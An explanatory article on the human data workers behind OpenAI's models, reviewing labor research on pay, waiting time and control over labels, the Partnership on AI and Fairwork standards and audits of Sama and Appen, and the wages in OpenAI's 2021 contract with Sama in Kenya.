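# OpenAI's data workers: labor critiques and sourcing standards

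## Who does AI data work, and what researchers have found wrong with it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, relies partly on human judgment to build its models. People write example answers for the models to imitate, rank the models' answers, label text and images, and sort through violent or sexual material so that the models can learn to avoid it. Human work that makes data usable for AI is called data enrichment, and the people who do it are called data workers. Most of those who work on OpenAI's models have contracts with other companies.

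Chatbots depend especially on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Workers compare several answers from a model and mark the best one, and the developer trains the model toward the kind of answer people prefer.

Researchers have studied data work for more than a decade and have found low pay, unpaid hours, short contracts, psychological harm from disturbing material, and workers with almost no say over these conditions. Very little of this research concerns OpenAI directly. Most of it covers vendors (the companies that supply the workers or their output) or the industry at large, so applying it to OpenAI requires an inference that is only sometimes safe.

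### The chain from OpenAI to a worker

OpenAI is the lead firm in this supply chain, meaning it buys the work and sets the terms. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe two main types of vendor for companies like OpenAI. An outsourcing company has managers and a fairly traditional hierarchy. A platform is a website where software assigns small tasks to freelancers, who mostly work from home. Outsourcing companies charge considerably more per piece, but many AI developers choose them because they expect better data.

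If a lead firm wants people to rank 50,000 answers, it agrees on a price with the vendor and writes instructions explaining what makes one answer better than another and what counts as a mistake. If the vendor is an outsourcing company, it then sets the wage, hours, speed targets and any counseling, all of which must fit within the agreed price. On a platform, the client offers a sum per task, and the worker gets nearly all of it if the answer passes a check. Platform workers can usually choose when to log on, but they control little else, and the platform can close their accounts.

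The chain can also be longer. In fieldwork at two vendors for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that some annotation companies pass parts of a large job to another company when they run short of staff.

*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets AI producers avoid managing workers and setting their wages while still benefiting from what they make. OpenAI does not formally decide what a vendor's employees earn, but the contract price limits what the vendor can pay them without losing money, and the client's deadlines shape the working day. A quality analyst in Buenos Aires told Miceli and colleagues that a prospective client would not pay for a second person to check the labels. The best-documented example of how OpenAI and a vendor divided these decisions is the contract with Sama in Kenya.

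Arguments about pay in this field use three different standards, and people often misunderstand each other because they mix them up. The minimum wage is the lowest pay that local law allows. A living wage covers a basic but decent life for a worker and dependents in a given place. The market wage is what employers there usually pay for such work, and it may be lower than a living wage. The minimum wage can be far below a living wage, as it was at the Buenos Aires vendor. In 2019 its annotators had steady jobs with benefits and earned $1.70 an hour, exactly the Argentine legal minimum. According to Miceli and colleagues, this left them far below the poverty line.

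### Costs that move to the worker

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri of Microsoft Research, gave the field much of its vocabulary. It draws on five years of research in the United States and India, with more than 200 interviews, tens of thousands of survey responses and dozens of behavioral experiments. Gray and Suri studied four platforms: Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open marketplace for small tasks; UHRS, which Microsoft built for its own use; LeadGenius, a startup; and Amara, a nonprofit that captions and translates video.

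"Ghost work" is Gray and Suri's name for paid human work that customers don't see because the service looks automatic. In one of their examples, an Uber driver in Chicago shaves off his beard, and his selfie no longer matches the photo on file. The software flags his account, and a woman at a kitchen table in Hyderabad has to compare the two pictures before a timer runs out, without the passenger noticing. By their count, about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or some 13,000 a day, involved a check like this.

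Gray and Suri argue that better software doesn't make these workers unnecessary, because of what they call the paradox of automation's last mile. When engineers automate a task, the new system can't handle some cases, so the company hires people to handle them. Their answers train the system until it can do that work itself. Each job is therefore temporary, but by the time it ends, the engineers have moved on to a harder task and need people again.

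RLHF seems to fit this pattern, because once a model can write fluent answers, someone has to judge them. This is an inference, since the book came out three years before ChatGPT and Gray and Suri did not study OpenAI. The paradox is also an extrapolation from history. Today's models can do much of the simple labeling the book describes without human help, and nobody has shown that new human tasks will always appear as fast as old ones disappear.

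The labor critique does not depend on that forecast. Employers used to pay to recruit, train and retain people. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019) claims that platforms, which appear to have eliminated these costs, have shifted them to workers. Part of the burden is time. Joan, who labels pictures in Houston, has to keep refreshing a page to find tasks. Justin had to label photos of "camelback couches" and spent a long while on Google, unpaid, finding out what one was.

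In a national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center in 2016, 30 percent of gig workers said they had done work at least once without being paid. Gray and Suri also met people in both countries who had lost their jobs and their final payment with no explanation and no way to appeal. The pay was also low. Joan made about $40 in a ten-hour day, and only 4 percent of MTurk workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Workers could hardly bargain, because a tenth of the clients posted nearly all the tasks.

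Whether the same costs fall on people who work for OpenAI's vendors depends on the contract. Somebody on a fixed shift at an outsourcing company does not spend the morning hunting for tasks. But this is not just a story about the MTurk of the 2010s, nor only about poor countries. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the nonprofit TechEquity published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 in-depth interviews. The main figures in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* are these:

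| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid time per week | 29 hours |
| Wait at the computer for tasks at least 3 hours a week | 66% |
| Wait more than 8 hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay for time without tasks | 30% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Regularly get tasks without adequate training | 87% |

At those medians, a worker makes $22,620 a year. Unpaid waiting also lowers the effective hourly rate. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

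The sample is small, both organizations campaign on the issue, and the respondents worked on products for big technology companies generally, not OpenAI in particular. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in the Global South. The unpaid waiting and thin benefits are similar, but the pay is not. The US rate of $15 is almost nine times what the Buenos Aires annotators earned in 2019, though a dollar buys less in the United States.

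As a model for reform, Gray and Suri point to companies that already treat workers better. LeadGenius set a minimum wage, gave its workers mentors and regular hours, and raised hourly pay by 8 percent for those who consistently worked their shifts. Amara helps its captioners work in teams and lets them negotiate pay. Gray and Suri also want a safety net that does not depend on where or how many hours a person works, reputations that workers can carry from one platform to another, and penalties for employers who misclassify workers or withhold their pay.

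### Who decides what a correct label is

AI researchers had long worried that data workers put their own prejudices into the labels. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin, instead examined how much freedom the workers had to apply their own views at all.

The answer at the two vendors in the 2020 study, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, was very little. For one project in Sofia, a face-recognition product for mobile phones, the client emailed instructions to draw a box around every face and label it with a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The annotators, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East, found this easy. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell from a photo that a woman was over 65, the project manager zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" Nobody on the team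 had questioned the categories. The founder said they usually obeyed the client when in doubt.

In one project at the Buenos Aires vendor, the client had, unusually, given no categories, and the team had to sort vehicles in gas station video by type. The annotators became anxious because they had nobody to tell them whether an SUV was a car, and the quality analyst told Miceli and colleagues that they tried to guess what the client would value. In ordinary projects, annotators take their doubts to a reviewer, who can pass them on to the team leader, then the quality analyst, and finally the client. People at every company said, in one form or another, that "quality" meant doing what the client expects.

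Miceli and Posada found much the same on a larger scale. They examined 210 instruction documents from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who order data. Clients used the instructions to impose their own categories, and workers who needed the money did not argue. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* recounts that the instructions repeatedly warned workers they could lose the job for departing from them. The labeling software gave workers no way to tell the client that a category made no sense.

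In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) advise researchers to study power and not only bias. They object to an assumption behind much of the work on annotator bias, that each item has a true label from which a prejudiced worker strays. Hube and colleagues, for example, had proposed in 2019 a way to reduce the effect of crowdworkers' extreme opinions. But if the client chose the seven ethnic labels, even an unbiased annotator would reproduce the client's view of ethnicity. The annotators might all agree, and the statistics would look excellent. Miceli and colleagues don't dismiss research on bias, but they say it looks at the people with the least control over the result. They would like researchers to ask who ordered the data, who wrote the categories and who was in a position to object to them.

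Labor conditions also affect the quality of AI. A worker who fears losing their job will follow a bad instruction without comment, so the developer never hears about it.

It is hard to say how well these findings apply to OpenAI. Both vendors in the 2020 study were "impact sourcing" companies, which recruit from poor and vulnerable groups, and Miceli's team chose them partly because such companies were the most willing to give researchers access. The three projects they describe all involved images. Choosing the better of two long answers probably leaves more to the worker's judgment than drawing a box around a face. If so, individual bias would matter more in RLHF than it did in Sofia, though the instructions would still come from the client.

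### Workers as researchers

By 2023 Miceli had become uneasy about this research, including the award-winning papers. Miceli's *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* explains that the papers had advanced Miceli's career, while the working conditions of the people in them had not changed. The alternative was the Data Workers' Inquiry, a joint project of two Berlin institutions and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded and directs. It is modeled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880, on the theory that only they could describe their own conditions properly.

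*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* describes how Miceli, Dinika and colleagues engaged 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, between 2023 and 2025. Each worker or group chose a question about their own workplace, took some training in research methods, and interviewed or surveyed colleagues. The project paid them €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours. The workers own the 21 resulting pieces, which include written reports, podcasts, comics and an animated film. Local lawyers read every piece before publication because many of the workers had signed secrecy agreements.

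Researchers also found problems with the agreements themselves. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika describe a worker who reviewed graphic material every day and whose agreement forbade her to discuss the job even with her psychotherapist. She said she worked for a call centre, and the therapy did not help. In Nairobi, workers admitted taking dangerous drugs to get through shifts of violent images. In Venezuela, one man received his pay in gift cards and had to find ways to turn them into money.

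The Inquiry's organizers required participants to be data workers and to be involved at some level in organizing their colleagues. That makes sense for safety, since workers who organize know the risks, but they are also more likely than their coworkers to have a grievance. The Inquiry can therefore show that something happens and what it is like, but not how often. Miceli and colleagues are open about other difficulties, such as how far to edit a worker's draft, or what to do with a participant who turned out to favor free-market policies in a project built on Marx. The Inquiry is also not an investigation of OpenAI. Many of its participants moderated content for Meta, though the biographies on Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* page include Mophat Okinyi, who helped train ChatGPT during its development.

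Other researchers have studied the same conditions with different methods. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) draws on questionnaires and interviews with 911 workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, and describes the work as precarious and low-paid. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces 17 firms that operate in 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers who filled in its questionnaire reported short contracts, routine overwork and wages below the national average.

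All of that still relies on what workers say about themselves. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) covers only four cases, but it uses documents that came from the employers. European data-protection law lets people demand the personal data a company holds on them, and moderators in Africa used it to obtain their own employment documents from companies that transfer such data to Europe.

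### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Many data workers are glad to have the work, including many of those interviewed by critics of the industry. Every Argentine worker whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed was proud of the job. For many, it was the first desk job in a family that had always cleaned houses or worked on building sites. Juan, in Venezuela, earned about as much as he would have picking crops in Colombia, but he could stay at home with his family. Melba, also in Venezuela, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar, so even meager pay in dollars helped.

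Gray and Suri found that, depending on the platform, between 29 and 54 percent of workers gave something other than money as their main reason for doing the work, such as learning a skill or being their own boss. In a survey that UCLA Anderson Review summarizes, about 60 percent of platform workers did it alongside other work, though the sample was not representative. *'Ghost Work' in Modi's India* (2019), a review of Gray and Suri's book from the US think tank FPRI, has the subtitle "Exploitation or Job Creation?"

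Defenders of low pay usually build on this by arguing that two dollars an hour is decent money in Kenya or Venezuela and that paying more would upset the local economy. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, call this a myth. They write that data workers earn barely enough to survive and can't plan ahead or pay for their children's education, which keeps the next generation just as cheap to hire. They want pay to depend on the nature of the work and the value it creates, regardless of where the worker lives. Miceli and colleagues add that these workers are inexpensive and obedient precisely because they lack other jobs, so a buyer can hardly cite that lack as proof that the terms are fair.

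The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The fact that a job is better than harvest work is a good reason for OpenAI to keep buying data work in poor countries, but it doesn't determine the right price, since a job worth taking at $1.70 an hour is also worth taking at $3. The workers in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* roughly agree, since they object to the conditions and not to the work.

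If pay in Nairobi doubled, a client might move the contract to a cheaper country or hand more of the work to a model, and some people would lose jobs they wanted to keep. Williams and Miceli don't estimate how many, which is a gap in their critique. The risk seems small for a client as rich as OpenAI at the wages in question, but that is a guess about how the company would behave.

The critics also disagree about the remedy. Gray and Suri consider on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad" and want it designed better, with benefits, fair payment and room for people to help one another. A well-meaning company could do much of that by itself. Miceli and colleagues at DAIR see exploitation as built into the industry and want workers to have the power to contest it. Their project helped Kenyan data labelers launch an association and supported moderators in Germany who set up a works council.

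The difference matters in judging OpenAI. A contract that paid a living wage, covered waiting time and gave workers a way to appeal would largely satisfy Gray and Suri. DAIR's researchers would still ask whether the workers could form a union, talk about the job in public, and tell OpenAI that its instructions were wrong.

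## What the Partnership on AI and Fairwork require, and how compliance is checked

Two organizations have written detailed standards for data work. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups, has guidelines for companies that buy data work on how to set up a fair project. Fairwork, which began at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, examines vendors and platforms and scores most of them out of 10. Fairwork does its own checking, while companies that adopt PAI's guidelines check their own compliance.

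### PAI's guidelines for buyers

The Partnership on AI's two-page *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) require the buyer to pay every worker at least the living wage where that worker lives, and to pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. Before starting a new project, the buyer must run a small pilot with workers similar to those who will do the real job, to time the task and check that the instructions make sense. The other three guidelines cover choosing workers with suitable skills or backgrounds, giving them instructions that other workers have already tried out, and keeping a channel open for them to ask questions, report problems and contest rejected work.

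An open channel would let workers tell the client that a category makes no sense, which Miceli and Posada found they had no way to do. It would not give workers any power over the categories, and the guidelines do not mention unions.

The buyer also uses the pilot to set pay for workers who earn by the task. It divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a person can finish in an hour, counting time spent reading instructions, training and checking the work before submission. The latest version of Fairwork's principles has a similar formula and adds pay for corrections, unless the original work was plainly incomplete or fraudulent.

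Suppose each worker on a project compares 100 pairs of chatbot answers, in a place where the living wage is $6 an hour. The figures are invented:

| Activity | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing the two answers | 4.0 |
| Checking before submission | 0.5 |
| Instructions and training (60 minutes, spread over 100 tasks) | 0.6 |
| Corrections (one task in ten, 4 minutes each) | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.5 |

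At 5.5 minutes a task, the worker finishes about 10.9 tasks an hour, so the buyer has to pay 55 cents a task for the worker to earn $6 an hour. A buyer who timed only the comparing would expect 15 tasks an hour and pay 40 cents for each. The worker would then get $40 for 100 tasks, which take nine hours and ten minutes, and so earn $4.36 an hour.

People also work at different speeds. The Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers…*, a web version of the guidelines, advises against simply using the median time from the pilot, because half the workers could then earn too little. If the median in the example is 5.5 minutes and some careful workers need 8, those workers need 80 cents a task to earn a living wage. Fairwork's test is looser, since the time estimate should reflect "a typical worker rather than the fastest".

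### How a living wage is calculated

All of this depends on a living-wage figure, which can be calculated in more than one way. The version of Fairwork's principles that took effect in November 2025 uses the International Labour Organization (ILO) definition, under which workers must be able to earn a living wage in normal working hours. Where no official estimate exists, Fairwork takes one from bodies such as the Global Living Wage Coalition or from local research institutes.

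The Coalition uses the Anker method, which Richard and Martha Anker developed. Researchers add up the cost of a nutritious diet, decent housing and other essentials for a family of typical local size, plus a small margin for emergencies. They divide the total by the number of full-time earners such a family usually has, then allow for taxes.

A couple with two children might need $160 a month for food, $120 for housing and $160 for everything else, or $440 in all. If the parents hold 1.6 full-time jobs between them, each full-time job has to pay $275, before the margin and taxes. Leaving out the $80 for the children's food lowers this to $225. An employer could still call that a living wage and say it had followed the method, so a buyer needs to see the calculation as well as the result.

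### Questions for vendors, and for the buyer itself

PAI published drafts of two further tools for public comment in 2024. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* lists questions for a buyer to discuss with a vendor when choosing it, negotiating the contract, running the project and reviewing it afterward. They include whether the vendor ever withholds or delays wages, how many workers left in the past year and why, and whether it tracks keystrokes. Under the guidance, the two companies should settle during the contract negotiation who pays for better conditions and what happens if the vendor fails to provide them.

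The question of cost matters most because the client's price limits what a vendor can pay. PAI doesn't answer that question, and it sets no minimum standard for the replies, so a buyer could ask every question on the list and still sign the contract if it disliked what it heard.

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* sets out what a company should report about its own practice. It covers the shares of workers who are direct employees, contractors, vendors' staff and platform workers; the countries they work in; the support for people who see traumatic material; and any harms the company found and remedied. The 2024 draft does not call for vendors' names, actual wages or contract prices, so a company could complete the whole template without publishing any wages that an outsider could compare with a benchmark.

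According to *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*, by the Partnership on AI (PAI), one lesson from a 2023 workshop with AI developers is that companies need to act together to limit a "race to the bottom". PAI's most recent work moves toward such joint action. Both tools now exist in final form, according to PAI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, which was online by May 2026. PAI is also supporting an initiative by Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a long-standing partner, to form an industry working group and assess human rights across the sector.

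### What happened when DeepMind tried the guidelines

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tested the guidelines before the Partnership on AI (PAI) released them. The lab already had an ethics committee for research on human subjects, but PAI's *Background* to the case study explains that the committee's rules suited data work poorly because they assume that payment does not depend on completing a task successfully.

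The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes the replacement, in which a research team that needs data workers submits its plan to reviewers from several departments, including legal and security. The reviewers can allow exceptions to most of the guidelines for a good reason, but never to the living wage or to workers' means of contacting the researchers. DeepMind also banned mass rejections of work without cause and decided to use vendors only in regions where workers receive cash rather than gift cards.

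Setting the wage was difficult because some platforms tell the client only which country a worker is in, although living costs vary widely within countries, and don't always make it easy to pay different rates in one project. When DeepMind's researchers know only the country, they may use the national average, which can be too low for workers in expensive cities.

Some platforms also made it hard to talk to workers or to hire the same people again. The Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that some researchers worried about cost and delay, while DeepMind's management expected clear rules to save time and improve the data. PAI and DeepMind surveyed and interviewed the research teams, who were mostly pleased, but did not measure what changed for the workers. PAI acknowledges that this was difficult to assess so soon. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a large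 AI lab can follow the guidelines, but not of how much they help.

### How Fairwork awards points

Fairwork has five principles with two thresholds each, and a company can earn one point per threshold. According to its second assessment of Sama, a data-annotation company in Kenya and Uganda, Fairwork gathers evidence from public documents, from the company's managers and policies, and from confidential interviews with workers, sometimes along with a survey (Fairwork, 2025). Outside reviewers then score the evidence independently. The company sees the provisional score and can submit more evidence, or change its policies, before the score becomes final.

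The table shows simplified thresholds and the points for Sama and for Appen, a vendor whose site in the Philippines Fairwork also assessed.

| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama 2023 | Sama 2025 | Appen 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Local minimum wage | Living wage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe work | Paid leave and a safety net | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | Clear contracts that can last as long as the project | Secure employment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
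| Management | No bullying or discrimination, and a right to appeal | Limited data collection, explanations and appeals for automated decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | Freedom to organize and a collective voice | A recognized union or works council, or a role in governance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence that a company meets the standard, so the company may be breaking the standard or may have failed to prove that it meets it. Some of the zeros also arise because a company cannot earn the second point under a principle without the first. Sama, for instance, had stopped monitoring workers' screens, but it could not earn a point for that while workers still reported bullying and favoritism.

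Fairwork has tightened the rules since it set these scores. Under the November 2025 version, secrecy agreements must not stop workers from reporting health concerns or seeking support, which would cover the worker in the Data Workers' Inquiry who could not discuss her job with her psychotherapist. The new version also applies to platforms, where pay must not consistently fall below a living wage when time spent looking for tasks is counted as work.

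### Why Sama's score fell

Sama, which presents itself as an ethical employer, invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023, after Sama's work for OpenAI had ended. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sama at first appeared to meet none of Fairwork's principles. Workers described unpaid overtime, short contracts, sexual harassment and a culture of fear. Sama then made or promised 24 changes, including raises of up to 15 percent for a workforce of about 4,000, and received a final score of 5 points.

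For the follow-up, Sama refused the researchers access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey. The researchers looked for participants through unions, worker organizations and social media, and chose 32 current and recent workers. This probably attracted people with complaints, but Sama is poorly placed to object because a survey of the whole workforce would have been a check on that.

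Commitments had helped Sama earn points in 2023, but in 2025 Fairwork required policies and practices that already existed. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 earlier commitments. Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation, which it said followed the Anker method, left dependents out of the cost of food. It had raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238, but this was below independent estimates of a living wage. The other point it lost was for paid leave, which workers on casual contracts did not get.

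Sama's score probably fell because the earlier 5 was too high, since Fairwork had awarded part of it for promises. The lower score doesn't show that working at Sama became worse. Fairwork found that some conditions had improved, and recorded 22 further changes or commitments.

The stricter approach still relied heavily on documents. Workers told Fairwork that compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count these as working time and informed its staff, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point. Whether any worker's pay changed remains to be checked in the next assessment.

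### Appen, and the platforms OpenAI has used

Appen cooperated more. Fairwork (2025) visited its site in Imus, near Manila, received 129 valid survey responses from a workforce of about 1,400, and interviewed 14 workers. Appen scored 4 out of 10, one point more than Sama.

The two companies earned their points in different categories, so their totals are a poor guide to which of them treats workers better. Appen scored no points for conditions or contracts. On some projects it measures "tool time", the time a worker spends submitting tasks, and starts counting idle time after two minutes without activity. One annotator said she asked colleagues to click her mouse so she could go to the toilet. When a client has no tasks, Appen can put workers on unpaid leave.

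Appen also disputed the living-wage benchmark, which came from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group. Appen's managers argued that the figure should apply to a family's combined income. IBON replied that nobody could estimate how many earners each family has, and Fairwork applied the figure to each worker. Appen's argument was reasonable, since the Anker method divides a family's costs among its earners. Still, only 5 percent of the workers surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs.

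Fairwork (2025) separately rated 16 online platforms in its Cloudwork Ratings, including two with a connection to OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that it had hired labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks. Upwork scored 1 and Remotasks 2. Appen's platform scored 3, and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0.

These ratings describe whole platforms, and the people OpenAI found through Upwork may have had much better terms than is usual there. The two pay thresholds were also lower than those for Sama, and the higher one was a minimum wage. None of these Fairwork reports covers a project for OpenAI.

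### Certification for the companies that buy

Scoring vendors individually leaves out the companies that buy their services, so Fairwork now offers certification to buyers. Under Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, a buyer must be able to identify its suppliers, have enough leverage to make them cooperate, and let Fairwork contact workers. Certification can't go ahead if a supplier denies access, so a vendor that behaved as Sama did in 2025 might block a buyer's application.

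The lower level, Fairwork Onboard, lasts 12 months. It means that Fairwork has examined the project and the buyer has accepted a binding plan to fix the problems, but it does not certify that conditions are good. For the higher level, Fairwork Endorsed, the buyer has to carry out the plan and Fairwork has to verify the improvements.

Fairwork certification normally covers one defined project, so OpenAI could certify a single labeling contract and leave its others unexamined. Publishing the findings is also optional, and according to Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* page, a company can choose a confidential audit with no badge. In November 2026, Fairwork's certification website named no lead firm that had reached either level. The site's case studies are about vendors, including Sama.

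### Can voluntary standards raise pay?

In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) argue from fieldwork at Sama that competition pushes even a vendor with a social mission to put profit margins ahead of its workers, and that countering that pressure takes organized workers, civil society or regulation. A voluntary standard for vendors works only if they cooperate, and it does not govern the price the buyer pays. Some of these researchers also wrote Fairwork's first report on Sama.

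Fairwork can point to 56 changes that Cloudwork platforms made between its 2023 and 2025 ratings. Remotasks, for example, began paying workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before they annotate it. Appen gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, stopped using a monitoring program, and deleted a clause that let it collect data on union membership. These changes help workers, and no law required the companies to make them.

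Pay has changed much less. Sama raised pay in Kenya by about 2 percent in 2025, and none of Appen's 15 changes raised wages. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, most of them in Ukraine. Tinkogroup also made 15 changes, including adding a health and safety policy and removing a 10 percent cap on raises, but its workers still earned less than a living wage. The report gives no score, so Tinkogroup is hard to compare with other companies.

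This is roughly what Muldoon and colleagues would predict. A vendor can rewrite its grievance policy without asking a client for more money, but a large raise has to come from the contract price or the vendor's profit. Job security also depends on the client. In 2023, Sama promised contracts lasting until the end of a client's project only where the client had no right to cancel or shrink the project early. But Fairwork has not published the vendors' margins, so some vendors may be able to afford a living wage at current prices and choose not to pay it.

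Fairwork accepts that transparency alone won't correct the imbalance, and says this is why it certifies buyers. That seems the right response, but it relies even more on cooperation, because the buyer has to volunteer and then get its suppliers to take part.

Workers can use data-protection law to request their employment documents, even if their employer would never agree to a Fairwork assessment. The moderators in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* obtained theirs this way. Under European law, a company normally has a month to answer such a request. What an employer tells an assessor can then be checked against these documents.

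The method covers one worker at a time and works only where European law applies to the employer. It is also unlikely to reveal what the client paid, because the price in a contract between two companies is not a worker's personal data.

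## The standards applied to OpenAI's contract with Sama in Kenya

OpenAI does not disclose which vendors it uses, and most of what outsiders know about its agreement with Sama comes from one TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The investigation is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project. The contract terms come from the documents, but the accounts of workload and counseling come mostly from the four employees, and Sama disputes those accounts.

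In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI began sending them passages in November, and sent tens of thousands. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the labels helped it remove toxic text from training data and build a tool for detecting such text, which later became part of ChatGPT. Alex Kantrowitz, writing for TheWrap, described the work as RLHF, but the workers sorted passages into categories rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, so the contracts give little idea of what OpenAI pays for ranking.

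### How much of the $12.50 reached the workers

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* later confirmed the rate from documents. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior labelers. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, earned more. Sama gave Perrigo a higher pay range but declined to say which jobs were near the top of it.

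| Take-home pay, after tax | Per hour | Share of $12.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, lowest (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Agent who exceeded all targets (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Quality analyst who met all targets (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Lowest (Sama) | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Highest (Sama) | $3.74 | 29.9% |

The two lowest figures may describe the same wage. Perrigo converted an agent's basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings to $170, which is about 123.5 shillings to the dollar. IDH (2021), a Dutch sustainable-trade organization, used a rate of about 111, when the shilling was stronger. At that rate, Perrigo's $1.32 becomes $1.47, almost exactly Sama's minimum. This is only a guess about how Sama converted the wage, and it doesn't explain the $3.74 figure.

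Sama said the $12.50 hourly rate covered infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labelers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. The roughly $10 between that rate and a labeler's take-home pay had to cover these costs and the tax on the labeler's wages, so it was not all profit. Without a breakdown of the costs, outsiders can't tell how large Sama's margin was.

The number of hours worked is also unclear. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 covers 16,000 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for 36 people. But the work lasted around four months, and the contracts were meant to run until November 2022. Many of the workers may have spent only part of their time on OpenAI's project. Alternatively, Sama may not have billed for every hour. If so, it received less than $12.50 per hour worked, and the gap between what it received and what it paid workers was smaller than it appears.

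### Minimum wage and living wage

Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Perrigo compares the agents' pay of $1.32 an hour after tax with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, but a legal minimum normally applies to pay before tax. The agents' monthly pay allows a fairer comparison. They received $170 in basic salary plus a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. If both are before tax, an agent earned $240 for 180 to 195 hours, or between $1.23 and $1.33 an hour. This doesn't quite match the figure of $1.32 after tax, which may include payments that the article doesn't list. Commission for exceeding every target added about 12 cents an hour, so agents would still have earned less than the receptionist's minimum.

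That doesn't show Sama broke the law, since a data labeler is not necessarily a receptionist. How Sama's pay compares depends on which minimum wage is used. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) cites a study that puts typical pay at Sama's delivery center at about $301 a month, or 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Over 195 hours, that is $1.54 an hour, almost the same as the minimum for a receptionist.

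PAI's guidelines call for a living wage, which is harder to check because the available benchmarks from those years are for other parts of Kenya. For rural Kericho, a tea-growing area, the Global Living Wage Coalition (2023) estimated a living wage of 26,932 shillings a month before tax in June 2022. An agent's salary and bonus came to about 29,600 shillings before tax, 10 percent above that estimate, but the salary alone was 22 percent below it. For Kenya's coast, IDH lists a 2021 figure of 54,000 shillings from the WageIndicator Foundation, which uses a different method. An agent's salary and bonus came to about 55 percent of that, or less if the 54,000 is after tax.

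Nairobi is expensive by Kenyan standards, so the rural figure is almost certainly too low for it. The agents also exceeded that figure only because of a bonus for reading disturbing material, which they lost when the project ended. Cant and colleagues report that Sama began to guarantee a living wage only after Fairwork became involved in 2023. The contract probably failed to meet PAI's pay guideline, though the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the benchmark.

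Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. This claim has good support if the standard is market wages, but that does not make the pay a living wage. Vota describes an experiment in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants in Nairobi to different groups. Those who got Sama's training and a referral to its delivery center earned 37 percent more than the comparison group, while training without the referral made no difference.

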